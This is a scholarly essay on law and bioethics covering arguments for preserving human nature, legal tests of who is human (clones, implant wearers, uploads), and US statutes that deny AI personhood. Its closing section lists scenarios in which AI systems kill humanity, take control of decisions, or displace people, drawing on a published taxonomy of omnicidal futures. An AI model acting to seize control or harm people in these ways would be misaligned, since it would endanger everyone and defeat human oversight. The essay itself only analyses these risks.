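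Wienmeister (2022) defends Habermas by arguing that his critics misread him as predicting effects, when he was asking how people make sense of their lives. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) also finds Habermas's argument from autonomy promising. Wienmeister's reading makes Habermas more plausible but less useful to a legislator. It gives parents a reason to hold back, whereas a criminal court would want evidence that somebody had suffered.

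Habermas does notice one problem that only the law could solve. Once parents are free to alter their children's genes, a child whose genes they left alone can ask why they did not give her a better memory or more athletic ability. Parents cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to use the technology, because refusing is also a decision. A general ban would take the decision away from them, and children could again treat their talents as luck.

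Habermas's exception for disease also permits more than many of the laws he might seem to support. A doctor who treats an embryo for a terrible illness can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree. Our doctor in Lyon, who removes a fatal mutation, would therefore satisfy Habermas but breach article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. If states followed Habermas, they would keep the treaty's requirement of a medical purpose and drop its ban on heritable treatment.

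The exception still needs a boundary. Habermas counts a stronger immune system as consistent with medical goals, but not a better memory, because being unable to forget can be a curse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* calls the distinction between treatment and enhancement logically clear, but says its use and moral significance are debated. Legislators could set the boundary with a list of diseases. They would have to argue over each addition, which Habermas thinks is good.

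He also does not object to adults altering their own genes, and he denies that crossing a natural boundary is wrong in itself. His argument is therefore a reason to protect people from being designed by others, but not to stop a whole generation of adults from changing human nature in themselves.

### Fukuyama and Kass on a shared nature

Two American writers have defended human nature more directly. Francis Fukuyama is a political scientist, and Leon Kass is a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council. Fukuyama's main argument is political:

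1. People have equal rights because they share a human nature.
2. Enhancement could change that nature in some people but not in others.
3. Equal rights would then lose their foundation.
4. So the law should restrict enhancement.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama uses "Factor X" to mean the essential human quality that is left when we ignore everything that varies between people, such as skin colour, beauty and intelligence. In his short essay *Transhumanism* (2004), he asks what rights enhanced creatures would claim compared with the people they left behind. He also doubts that anyone could hold back once some had moved ahead, and expects the world's poorest people to miss out.

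Kass worries more about what would happen to the people who are enhanced. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, he fears that pursuing perfection could diminish us and put the best possibilities of human life out of reach. According to *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Human Dignity*, a First Things review of one of his books, he expects people who treat health as the greatest good to sacrifice moral and spiritual goods for it. He thinks we owe our given nature a particular respect.

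In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) argues against the idea that human nature deserves such respect. He points out that human nature includes bad traits as well as good ones, and sees no reason to think that removing some of the bad would endanger too much of the good. He also denies that we need human nature as a standard, because we already judge parts of it to be bad and so must have some other idea of what is good.

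Daniel Groll and Micah Lott describe this pair of objections in *Is There a Role for 'Human Nature' in Debates About Human Enhancement?* (2015). If human nature includes both good and bad traits, the mere fact that a trait is natural seems to be no guide to whether we should keep it. They give arrogance as an example of a natural trait that is bad for us.

A defender of Kass could answer that what is good for a creature still depends on what kind of creature it is. Deep friendships are good for people but would be no use to an octopus, so changing our nature enough might also change what could make us happy. This is a good reason to be careful with traits such as attachment or grief, which can hurt us but are also part of things we value. The argument doesn't apply to a tendency to heart disease, though, and a sensible enhancer could agree that we should understand human life better before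 changing it.

Kass warns that people who mastered their own nature would end up like the pacified citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that most of these characters have worse minds than ours because their rulers deliberately stunted them. The novel is a good argument against letting a government design its citizens, and Article 214-1 of the French Penal Code would probably apply to such a government's officials. The novel is much less relevant to parents who want a healthier or cleverer child.

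Buchanan's objection is weaker against Fukuyama, who can admit that human nature is full of faults because he needs only the claim that sharing it makes us equal. Bostrom answers that there is no fixed amount of moral recognition. Western societies extended full status to men without property, women and people who were not white, without taking it from anyone else. He thinks they could do the same for posthumans, and perhaps for some apes or human-animal chimeras.

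The comparison is less reassuring than Bostrom suggests. Those earlier groups won recognition partly by showing that they were the same as the people who already had it, whereas enhanced people might claim to be different and better. Agar (2012), who once defended liberal eugenics, argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible, and that it would be bad to create them. If he is right, the danger is that enhanced people might be justified in claiming priority over everyone else.

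Buchanan rejects this because he treats personhood as a threshold. Everyone who passes it has the same status, however clever or kind they are. The law already works this way, since a Nobel prizewinner has no more right to life than anyone else. Legislators could declare enhanced people equal to everyone else whatever philosophers decided about their status, but that rule would be harder to keep if enhanced people controlled the legislature.

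Factor X itself would be unworkable as part of a criminal law. In These Times' *All Too Human*, a hostile review of Fukuyama's book, reports that he treats Factor X as an emergent property of the whole genome. If it doesn't depend on any particular gene, no expert witness could say whether an edit had damaged it. Under the rule of strict construction, a court would struggle to convict anyone of damaging it.

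According to the same review, Fukuyama expects drugs to deliver most of the imagined benefits of genetic engineering before genetic engineering does. He is therefore worried about inequality, whatever its source. The natural remedies are to control who can buy enhancements, pay for useful ones from taxes, and outlaw discrimination against people without them.

### Would a new species enslave the old one?

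George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whose draft treaty would ban cloning and heritable edits, made the most alarming argument. They predicted that a posthuman species would probably look down on ordinary humans as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might see this coming and kill the posthumans first. The argument has four steps:

1. Heritable genetic changes could produce a new human species.
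2. Two human species would be likely to enslave or kill each other.
3. The law should forbid experiments that predictably lead to genocide.
4. So it should forbid heritable genetic changes.

History offers some support for the second step, since powerful groups have often enslaved or massacred weaker ones. But the perpetrators and victims of every recorded genocide belonged to the same species. People can invent a hierarchy without any important biological difference, so preventing a new species would not prevent genocide. History also shows that large differences in power are dangerous, which supports the three lawyers' argument.

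The nearest real precedent is the meeting of Homo sapiens and the Neanderthals, whom many scientists class as a separate species. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still dispute whether the main cause was violence, competition, climate or small numbers. The two groups also had children together, and most people outside Africa still carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. One case with a disputed cause doesn't show that genocide is "predictable", as the lawyers called it, but it isn't very reassuring either.

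Bostrom also doubts the first step. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with everybody else, rather than two separate groups. A few changed genes would not stop an edited person from having children with an unedited one, so the groups would keep mixing. Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, agrees that radical enhancement could speed the arrival of a new species. But he thinks this would happen in the very long term and through many changes adding up, so our doctor in Lyon could hardly be the person who caused it.

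Even if two groups did form, Bostrom thinks ordinary institutions could keep the peace. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could gang up and kill or enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but do not. This example is too easy, because tall people have no common interests and their height gives them little control over armies or courts. A better comparison is a rich, educated caste that marries within itself and runs the government. Such castes have often treated everyone else badly.

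The prediction also has a moral problem, because it involves two different crimes. In one, ordinary humans murder posthumans out of fear. The edited people are then the victims, and the prejudice of their attackers is at fault. States don't forbid a religious minority to have children on the grounds that bigots might kill them. Preventing people's births would be a strange way to protect them from murder, and states usually punish the murderers instead.

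In the other crime, posthumans enslave us. A ban would make more sense here, because the danger comes from their power as well as their attitudes. States already restrict private armies without waiting for one to attack. But the ban would have to target the creation of people or groups able to dominate everyone else, and removing a mutation that causes cystic fibrosis doesn't create them.

Bostrom accepts that if a being were so capable that one or a few of its kind could take over the planet, its makers should have to present a strong case that creating it is safe. He gives superintelligent machines as an example. He sees no similar need for slower improvements in human health and ability.

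*Humanism for personhood*, published by the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to enhancement, accuses Annas and Andrews of "human-racism" for basing human rights on membership of the species. The charge is too strong, since Annas and Andrews were trying to protect people from slavery. But Bioy's worry about locating humanity in DNA applies here too, because doing so might encourage the contempt for outsiders that they feared.

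### Taking humanity's side

So far the arguments have tried to show that changing human nature would be bad by some general standard. One can also argue that human beings are entitled to care about their own way of life without proving that it is best:

1. People may reasonably favour the ways of life that are theirs, without thinking them superior to all others.
2. Human ways of life depend on roughly the capacities and lifespans we have now.
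3. Radical enhancement could bring them to an end.
4. So humans may reasonably act to preserve them, including by law.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended something like the first premise in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought the universe had no point of view from which human beings could matter more than anything else. He argued that our values are human values and that we have no others to judge by. In his view, "he's a human being" is a perfectly good reason to rescue a stranger.

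Williams imagined wise, fair and benevolent aliens who conclude after careful study that the world would be better without us. Once a human has heard their reasons, he wrote, the only question left is "Which side are you on?", and he thought the human could still decline to help them.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar applied a related idea to enhancement, arguing that some experiences are valuable for members of one species but may not be for another. A being who lived for thousands of years and thought far faster than we do might find our marriages, friendships and novels trivial, while we value them, and neither of us would be mistaken. On this view, we would lose something real by becoming such beings, even if they were glad to exist.

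This argument faces the charge of speciesism, a term that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He uses it for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and compares it to racism. Racists have also appealed to group loyalty by asking people which side they were on. If a posthuman can suffer and make plans, the fact that it is not human seems a poor reason to ignore its interests.

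Williams thought the comparison with racism failed. "He's white" sounds like no reason at all, so racists usually feel they have to invent others, such as that another race is lazy or dangerous. He describes well how people talk today, but in some societies "he's one of us" needed no explanation when it meant race or tribe, and people's acceptance of a reason doesn't make it a good one.

Partiality is easier to defend if it means loving one's own way of life without claiming a right to harm others. Parents may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, but they may not push the stranger's child out of a school. Similarly, we may want human life to continue and work to make that happen, while treating any posthumans who already exist as our equals.

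Whether we may stop them from existing is a harder question. The people a law would restrain are human too, and some of them want to change. A state that values a minority language can pay for schools and broadcasters, but it shouldn't prosecute parents for speaking another language at home. Habermas makes this point about cultures. He opposes preserving them the way we conserve species, and thinks they must survive by convincing a new generation that is free to refuse them.

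The argument is stronger if people who want to stay as they are can no longer do so. Suppose most employers came to expect an enhanced memory. People who valued an ordinary human life could keep it only by giving up their careers, and many would reluctantly enhance themselves or their children. Fukuyama worried about this pressure to follow others. A law could then limit the competition or protect people who refused, much as limits on working hours protect people who want an evening at home.

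### Precaution and people who cannot consent

The most practical argument does not need a theory of human nature:

1. Editing an embryo affects a future person who cannot consent, and perhaps her descendants.
2. If the edit causes harm, nobody may be able to undo it.
3. The law should forbid a procedure that risks grave, irreversible harm to people who cannot consent, until there is good evidence that it is safe.
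4. So it should forbid heritable editing for now.

The philosophers John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who favour enhancement, reply that refusing to edit a child's genes is also a choice made for the child. Nobody consents to being born with Huntington's disease. Parents who leave their child's genes to chance impose a risk on her, just as parents who edit them do. Bostrom is blunter, writing that a real parent who behaved like Mother Nature would be in jail for child abuse and murder.

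They are right about consent. A future child can't agree to be edited or to be left unedited, so her lack of consent cannot by itself count against editing. If it did, it would also count against having children at all.

The reply works less well against the point about evidence. Doctors know fairly well how often ordinary conception goes wrong, because it has happened billions of times, while they have almost no experience of edited children. One also has to ask what parents would do if they could not edit. Take a couple who both carry one faulty copy of the same gene, so that each child has a 25 per cent chance of a serious disease. Suppose, purely for illustration, that editing would leave a 5 per cent chance of serious harm:

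- **Leaving it to chance:** 25 per cent risk
- **Editing:** 5 per cent risk
- **Screening embryos:** close to 0 per cent risk from that disease

Editing looks much better than leaving a child's genes to chance, but much worse than screening embryos. Harris and Savulescu's reply is therefore strongest for the rare couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, for example because both parents have the same recessive disease. Even these couples could use donated eggs or sperm. A ban on editing would then deny them a child genetically related to both of them, which is a serious loss, but it would not have condemned any child to be ill.

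Both men also want to go beyond treating disease. In 2001 Savulescu proposed a principle of "procreative beneficence", under which parents should select the child who can expect the best life. The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*, which argues against Harris, quotes his hope of replacing Darwinian evolution with "enhancement evolution". The claim that refusing is a choice does not justify going that far. It shows only that parents must compare the two options, and a healthy embryo with an average memory faces no disaster that would justify an untested edit.

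The word "irreversible" needs care as well. For the child, the change is permanent in practice. For the species, it usually isn't. Suppose an edit alters one of her two copies of a gene and has no effect on how many children people have. Each of her children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. If people have two children on average, then:

2 children × ½ chance of inheriting the edit = 1 expected carrier in each generation

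A single edit does not spread on average, and it will most likely die out by chance within some generations. An edit could change the species only if it gave its carriers more children or if many clinics repeated it.

Hans Jonas feared that genetic technology would put future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom answers that our descendants will probably have better technology and could reverse our choices. That may be true of later generations, who could edit or screen their own embryos, but it would not remove the edit from the first edited person's body. Precaution is therefore mainly a reason to protect her, and only a weak reason to protect the species.

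### Which arguments justify prison?

A criminal law should define the forbidden act clearly, address a serious wrong or danger, and achieve something that milder rules cannot. Showing that an act is undesirable is not enough. By this standard, the various arguments for preserving human nature support quite different laws.

| Argument | What it protects | Does it depend on genes? | Strongest law it supports |
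|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas | Authorship of one's life, and equality between generations | Partly, because the designer's choice is fixed in the body | Regulation that limits editing to disease |
| Fukuyama | Equal rights | No | Fair access and anti-discrimination law; criminal law against schemes to create a superior class |
| Kass | The best possibilities of human life | No, since drugs could also undermine them | Little beyond public debate and education |
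| Annas and colleagues | Survival and freedom | No, since the danger is domination | Criminal law against creating beings able to dominate everyone else |
| Williams and Agar | Human ways of life | Only where genes affect our capacities | Protection for people who refuse enhancement |
| Precaution | The health of the edited child and her descendants | Yes, for heritable editing | A criminal ban until there is good evidence of safety |

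Precaution is the best argument for the bans on gene-edited babies in countries such as Japan. Implanting an edited embryo is easy to define, the possible injury is grave, and a fine might not deter a rich clinic. But precaution cannot justify a permanent ban, and it does not help a legislator who wants to protect the species by forbidding even safe edits.

The best argument for making eugenics a crime, as France does, is that it protects equality, which is close to the reason Delmas-Marty gave. A scheme to breed a ruling class would wrong everyone ranked below it, even if every child were healthy and every parent agreed. This also explains why the crime requires organised selection.

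A thirty-year prison sentence for cloning is harder to justify. Habermas shares Jonas's worry about a clone's freedom, but any harm to her freedom would depend heavily on her family. The danger of the procedure is a better reason, though that reason would disappear if cloning became safe.

Laws about embryos are also a clumsy way to protect equality or freedom from domination. A drug or brain implant that gave a small class of people power over everyone else would raise Fukuyama's worry, but a ban on heritable editing would not cover it.

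## Whom does the law count as human, and would enhanced people or uploads qualify?

Most legal systems would count a clone or a gene-edited child as human, but none would clearly count an upload, a hypothetical digital copy or continuation of a person's mind. The reasons are hard to find in the legal texts, which use the term "human being" without defining it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives rights to all human beings but has no definition of the term, and the Oviedo Convention leaves the definition to each state. In 2004, in the case of a woman in France who lost her pregnancy through a doctor's mistake, the European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether a fetus belongs to the "everyone" whose life the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

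Courts have managed without a definition of "human" because nearly all the doubtful cases have concerned the beginning or end of a life, and between those points it was obvious who was human. A few legal rules do contain something like a test, but they lead to different results for beings that nobody has made yet.

### Four tests

The oldest test is birth to a human mother. In France, a child who is born alive and viable becomes a legal person and remains one until death, according to *Transhumanisme(s) & droit(s)*, a University of Caen research report (Cayol and Gaillard, 2022). Doctors judge viability partly by weight, with a threshold of 500 grams, and do not check the child's DNA.

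Jurists used to require human form as well. The seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat thought that a creature without it could not inherit, even if a woman had given birth to it and it had lived. He made an exception for a "monster" that had the essentials of the human form. Modern judges have abandoned this condition. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, though the operation would kill the weaker one. The judges nevertheless rejected any suggestion that she was less than a human being.

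A test based on birth would readily include posthumans. If each generation edits its children slightly more than the last, every child still has a mother who counts as human, so every child counts as human too. Under this test, gradual enhancement could never end humanity, however different from us our descendants became.

The second test comes from an American statute of 2002, which Congress passed to protect infants who survive an abortion. In federal law, the words "person" and "human being" include every infant "member of the species homo sapiens" who is born alive at any stage of development. An infant is born alive if it has left its mother's body completely and then breathes, has a heartbeat or moves its muscles voluntarily. The statute gives no way to tell whether an infant belongs to the species. Its definition of birth also refers to a mother's body, so a child from an artificial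 womb would not fit the wording. That child would probably still be a person, because the statute does not limit the words to the infants it describes.

A third test would be genetic, but no state seems to use DNA alone. Human DNA is not enough to make something a person. HeLa cells, which laboratories around the world grow, descend from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American patient who died in 1951. They have human DNA, but nobody thinks a dish of them is a person. French courts once let a woman prove that she had delivered a mole, a growth that can develop from a fertilised egg, and not a child. It is also hard to say which DNA would be necessary, since, as Robert and Baylis pointed out, no set of genes is found in all humans and in no other animal.

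The fourth test comes from a 2011 American statute that bars patents on any claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". Congress did not define the phrase. Dave Weldon, the congressman who wrote an earlier version of the rule, said it covered every stage from embryo to adult, however the organism was produced, including by cloning. The rule exists to stop people from owning other people. The patent office had already announced in 1987 that the constitution forbids property rights in a human being.

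### Human beings who are not persons

French law separates the question of who is human from the question of who is a legal person, while the American statute combines them. *Quels droits de l'Homme pour l'humain « programmé » ?* (Bioy, 2018) distinguishes things, human beings and legal persons, which can hold rights and duties. A company is a legal person without being human, and an embryo is a human being but not yet a legal person. Slaves were once also human beings without legal personhood, so the distinction can determine whether a human being can hold rights.

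French law gives some protection to human beings who are not persons. Article 16 of the Civil Code guarantees respect for the human being from the beginning of life, and Article 16-1-1 requires people to treat human remains with respect, dignity and decency. In 2010 the Court of Cassation applied Article 16-1-1 to a commercial exhibition of corpses. French legislators could therefore protect a new kind of being without making it a person, but the protection might be weak. Bioy observes that courts and statutes already sacrifice the interests of mere human beings to those of persons, and French abortion law is an exception to Article 16's guarantee of respect.

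Legislators can also take legal personality away. Until 1854, French law imposed "civil death" on some convicts, who lost their legal existence while still alive. Bioy imagines civil death returning in a society of enhanced people, where the state might punish an offender by removing an implanted capacity and the status that came with it.

### Five cases

The table applies each test to five beings. Only the first and the third exist today.

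| | Birth to a human mother | US statute of 2002 | Human DNA | US patent bar | French law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gene-edited child** | Human | Human | Human, since an edit changes a tiny part of the genome | Human organism | Human being and person |
| **Clone** | Human | Human | Human | Human organism | Human being and person |
| **Person with extensive implants** | Human | Human if born alive as an infant of the species | Human | Human organism, though companies can patent the implants | Human being and person |
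| **Being of mixed human and animal origin** | Human if a woman gives birth to it; otherwise not | Unclear, because the statute does not define the species | Depends on which cells one tests | Unclear; probably barred if it is close to human | Unsettled |
| **Upload** | Not human | Not human | Not human, as it has no DNA | Not an organism | Neither a human being nor a person |

The results for the first three are so consistent that a court would be very unlikely to decide wrongly. Any worry about edited or cloned people must therefore be about how others would treat them, not whether they are human.

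The tests conflict when applied to the mixed being. A monkey with a largely human brain would fail the birth test, although it might think more like us than any other animal does. A woman could in theory give birth to a creature with mostly animal cells, and it would pass that test. French lawyers have not agreed on the mixed being's status, and Cayol and Gaillard leave the question open.

### Does a ban on cloning endanger clones?

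The American legal commentator Zelony (2005) argued in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* that cloning bans might harm the people they were meant to protect. Zelony assumed that somebody would eventually clone a human being. If the law only makes this a crime, it does not address the child, who may grow up in a society that treats her existence as an offence. Zelony proposed that any international treaty on cloning should include a sentence guaranteeing clones the same human rights as everyone else, whether or not their creation was legal.

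Neither the UN declaration on cloning, which the General Assembly adopted that year, nor the French provisions on crimes against the human species contain such a sentence.

Zelony admits that most people assume clones would have human rights automatically, and the assumption is sound. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and it sets no condition on how they were conceived. Article 2 forbids discrimination on grounds of birth, and Article 6 gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. States already apply these principles to children whose conception was a crime. Germany punishes incest between brother and sister, but their children are full legal persons.

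A clone could still suffer from the ban in other ways. France forbids surrogacy, and for years its authorities refused to recognise French couples as the legal parents of children whom American surrogates had carried for them. The children had no secure legal tie to the people raising them, though the authorities did not deny that they were human or had rights. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held that France had violated the children's right to private life. A cloned child would be in a worse position. French law would treat the woman who gave birth to her as her mother, while the person who supplied the cells might be her father, her twin or neither, and could be in prison for ten years.

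The gene-edited children in China also risk getting too much attention. In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, asked the government to set up a special centre to look after them and to sequence their genomes regularly. They meant well, and the children may need medical care that others do not. But a lifetime of compulsory tests would be a heavy burden to place on them because of a crime someone else committed.

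Legislators could easily adopt Zelony's sentence, and it might discourage prejudice. But a clone would benefit more from clear rules about parentage, nationality and medical privacy, which a general promise of equal rights does not provide.

### A robber with a bionic arm

A person with implants is still human, but implants complicate criminal law, which treats bodies and objects differently. Cayol and Gaillard cite the lawyer Audrey Darsonville's example of a robber who hits his victim with a bionic arm. If the arm is part of his body, he has committed theft with violence, which carries a maximum sentence of five to fifteen years, depending on the injury. If the arm is an object, it may count as a weapon, which would raise the maximum to twenty years.

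Under French law, any dangerous object that somebody uses to injure another person counts as a weapon, and a metal arm could easily qualify. But in 1985 the Court of Cassation held that dentists could not claim back a patient's dentures over an unpaid bill, because creditors have no right to hold objects that are an integral part of a person. Some French lawyers call these objects "persons by destination", things that become part of a person through use.

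The same question arises if a thief tears the arm off. Simple theft carries three years in prison, while theft that causes mutilation carries fifteen. To get the higher sentence, a prosecutor would have to argue both that the arm was an object that could be stolen and that losing it mutilated the victim's body. A court that followed the dentures case could avoid this contradiction by treating the attack as violence against the person.

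Brain implants raise doubts about criminal responsibility. Suppose a hacker takes control of a woman's implant and makes her arm strike a stranger. Under Article 122-2 of the French Penal Code, a person is not responsible for acts she committed under a force she could not resist. That force can come from inside the body, so the defence could cover a chip in her head if she proves she could not have resisted it. If the chip malfunctioned and made her seriously ill, she could rely on the defence of mental disorder instead. French law seems able to handle these cases without new principles.

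Whether the law should discourage augmentation altogether is a political choice. Kurek (2018), in *Le transhumanisme en droit pénal*, considers bionic limbs, brain implants, gene therapy and the downloading of consciousness. According to Kurek, as quoted in the Caen report, legislators can restrict these technologies to keep society from losing its character, but this also restricts people's control over their own bodies. Alternatively, they can permit the technologies and accept that some uses may violate human dignity.

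Another French lawyer, Damien Roets, has explored how far a ban on human augmentation could go. He would base the ban on equality, because augmentation might divide humanity into two species, the augmented and everybody else. Under such a ban, courts would treat transhumanist operations without a medical purpose as violence against the patient. Parliament would widen the crime against the human species to cover augmentation, including attempts to extend life, and states would add similar practices to the Rome Statute.

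Cayol and Gaillard doubt that this would work. The patients would have asked for their operations, and the European Court of Human Rights gives great weight to consent when deciding whether a state may punish people for what they do to a willing person's body. They also think every member state would have to agree to change the Rome Statute. That overstates the difficulty, because two-thirds of the members can adopt an amendment, although a new crime would bind only the states that accepted it. Roets himself ended pessimistically, suggesting that if technology has escaped human control, we can only welcome the augmented human.

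A deeper problem with Roets's proposal is that augmented people would be both the supposed victims of the crime and the evidence of it. A law that described them as a separate species would encourage the division he wants to prevent, and some of them might have received their implants as children.

### What would happen to an upload?

Nobody can upload a human mind, and Cayol and Gaillard do not expect it to happen soon. The usual proposal is to scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer, perhaps destroying the brain layer by layer. In a hypothetical case, a woman called Anna undergoes this procedure in Lyon, and a program afterwards claims to be her.

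Anna is legally dead. French law requires proof that the brain has been destroyed before doctors remove organs, and otherwise allows any proof of death. The scan meets both standards. She would also be dead under the laws of American states, which generally treat a person as dead if breathing and circulation have stopped irreversibly. Because these criteria concern her body, she would still count as dead even if her upload objected that she is still thinking.

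Anna's death ends her marriage, and her property passes to her heirs. The upload cannot inherit because the French Civil Code requires an heir to exist when the deceased dies or to be a child already conceived, and software started a day later meets neither condition. The technician may face a murder charge, because consent is no defence to killing in France. Waiting until Anna had died naturally would avoid that charge, but the technician would then be legally responsible for cutting up her remains.

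The crime of cloning would not apply to uploads, because it concerns the birth of a child. The Caen report notes that it would not even cover a scientist who printed a complete adult body from a person's cells. An upload is further from the definition, because it has no genes and is not born.

Anna's lawyers might argue that she survived because her memories and character did. The philosopher John Locke defended a similar view of personal identity in 1694. He thought a person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same self at different times and places, and that this self could pass from one substance to another. If he was right, the upload is Anna and should keep her rights.

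Copying makes this hard to accept. Suppose that the technician starts the program twice:

1. The first copy remembers Anna's life, so it is Anna.
2. The second copy remembers it equally well, so it is Anna too.
3. If both are Anna, they are the same person as each other.
4. But one copy may be in Lyon while the other is in Paris, and each soon has experiences that the other lacks.

If one person can only be in one place at a time, the third and fourth steps cannot both be right, so shared memories are not enough to make someone the same person. There is also a practical legal reason not to give every copy Anna's rights, since a thousand copies would then have a thousand votes and would all own her flat.

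A scan that left Anna unharmed would be simpler, because she would remain the legal person and the upload would be at most somebody new. It seems best to treat every upload this way, even one whose original has died. Legislators could then decide whether uploads deserve rights without also deciding whether they are the people they remember being. Anna could leave money in her will for a foundation that looked after her upload, but her marriage, her vote and her criminal record would end with her.

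Gradual replacement is the hardest case. If doctors replaced Anna's brain cells one at a time with artificial ones, she might walk and talk throughout, and no one would ever have a reason to sign a death certificate. She would begin as a person with implants and end as something like an upload in a human body. A court would almost certainly keep treating her as Anna, since she was born human and never died. The legal difference between her and the program in the laboratory would then depend on her body and continuity, not on what her mind was made of.

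### Citizenship for persons

The American sociologist James Hughes thinks the law is wrong to base rights on being human. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that "citizenship is for persons, not humans". In his view, a being is entitled to rights if it can think and feel, whatever its genome. He describes the contrary view as a kind of racism. Under his test, clones, augmented people and a mixed being with a mind like ours would all be citizens. An upload would also qualify if it were actually conscious rather than just behaving as though it were.

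Hughes explains better than the birth test why we should care about these beings, because a creature that can suffer and make plans has interests, whoever its mother was. But his test is much harder to apply, since there is no agreed way to find out whether a program is conscious, while a registrar can record a birth in minutes. His test could also exclude people whom the law now protects. A newborn cannot reason, and someone with advanced dementia may have lost most of the capacities Hughes values. The birth test covers both without assessing their capacities.

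These objections apply only to replacing the birth test. A legislature could instead add to it, giving rights to everyone who is born human and to any other being that proves it can think and feel.

Some French scholars would resist even that. *Droits de l'homme et anthropogenèse du transposthumain*, an article on the rights of transhumans and posthumans, starts from the French Declaration of 1789, under which men "are born and remain free and equal in rights". The article interprets this as giving rights to a being who comes into the world in a human body, not to every intelligent system that might be a person in some other sense. It revives the old idea of human form as an outer limit, which would exclude a mind without a body. Implants and edited genes do not put people outside the limit as long as others still recognise them as human. For example, the British government let Neil Harbisson,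 a colour-blind artist, wear the antenna attached to his skull in his passport photograph.

However, recognition by others is a risky foundation for rights. Domat's contemporaries failed to recognise some newborn children as human. If rights depend on an institution's recognition, a government could also choose to recognise an upload, so the argument shows at most that an upload has no rights until somebody grants them.

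Bioy's answer is more political. He argues that humans make law for humans, and that resembling us does not entitle a machine to anything. If legislators ever give androids a legal status, he thinks they should do it because it serves human interests. In his view, making androids persons because they seem human would mean giving up our sovereignty. He believes it would also harm equal dignity, which is valuable because it belongs to all humans and only to them.

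He does not think dignity is enough protection by itself, though. The Roman *dignitas* was a rank that raised some people above others, and it came to mean equality only under the influence of Christianity. An enhanced elite could restore the older meaning. Bioy therefore worries less about whether enhanced people would count as human than about what would happen to everyone else. People without enhancements might be in the position that disabled people are in now, and the last human right might be the right to refuse enhancement. In the Caen report, the philosopher Catherine Larrère disagrees with the general line of argument and calls it highly debatable that giving rights to non-humans would threaten the equal dignity of humans. Companies have had legal personality for centuries without making anyone less human, which supports her view.

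### Would laws against AI personhood catch an upload?

Several American states have ruled out legal personality for AI systems. Idaho did so first, in 2022, by denying personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its definition of "person" in 2023. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's courts and agencies from recognising personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, bodies of water and the weather. The lists extend beyond AI because legislators were also worried about campaigns to give rights to nature, such as one on behalf of the Great Salt Lake.

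The sentence in Idaho's law does not define artificial intelligence, so whether it covers an upload is uncertain. An upload would be a program running on a machine, and a judge might call it AI for that reason alone. Its lawyers would answer that nobody designed its intelligence, which developed naturally in a human brain before someone copied it. They could add that the legislators were thinking of chatbots and had no view about copies of dead people. These are civil laws, so the rule of strict construction would not decide the matter, and a judge could consider their purpose.

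The other items on the lists don't help much with uploads. An upload that talks and makes plans is hardly an "inanimate object", although the computer that runs it is one. Utah's list ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. Biologists use taxonomic domains to classify living organisms, so this clause would cover a fungus but not a program.

A 2025 Ohio bill used much wider language. It defined AI to include any software or machine that simulates humanlike cognitive functions, and it would declare all such systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood and marriage. This wording would cover uploads, since an upload is almost by definition a simulation of human thought. The declaration about sentience is odd in a statute, because whether an upload feels anything is a question of fact that legislators cannot settle by voting.

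None of these texts would take rights away from people with implants. A brain implant that contains AI would have no rights of its own, but the person wearing it would still have theirs. Anna would be harder to classify once all her brain cells were artificial, and the statutes don't specify when a person with AI in her head would become an AI.

An upload would not be a person in Ohio, Utah or France unless a legislature or court made it one, and that was already true before anyone passed a law about AI. The statutes matter less for uploads than they seem to, because they mainly stop judges and officials from granting personhood on their own. A later legislature could repeal them, and if the US Supreme Court ever held that an upload was a "person" under the federal constitution, that ruling would override them.

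## Would existing law reach the displacement of humanity by AI?

Existing law would cover only some of the ways AI could displace humanity. People who used AI to kill everyone would be committing murder and, in most scenarios, a crime against humanity. Doctors who edited children into a new kind of being would break the bans on heritable genome editing. But no current law clearly stops people from handing control of their civilisation to AI, or from choosing not to have children until few humans are left.

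### Four scenarios

Published accounts of how AI might displace humanity describe at least four outcomes:

- **Killing:** AI systems kill everyone, or people use AI to do it.
- **Loss of control:** people live on, but AI systems make the decisions that shape their future.
- **Dwindling:** people freely stop having enough children, while AI takes over the roles they leave.
- **Transformation:** people edit their genes, merge with machines or upload their minds until their successors are no longer clearly human.

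*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts killings by who intended them: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or AI itself. It illustrates each type with a story, meant as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to do nearly all the work. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same farmland, and people starve. In the story about an institution, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its own staff.

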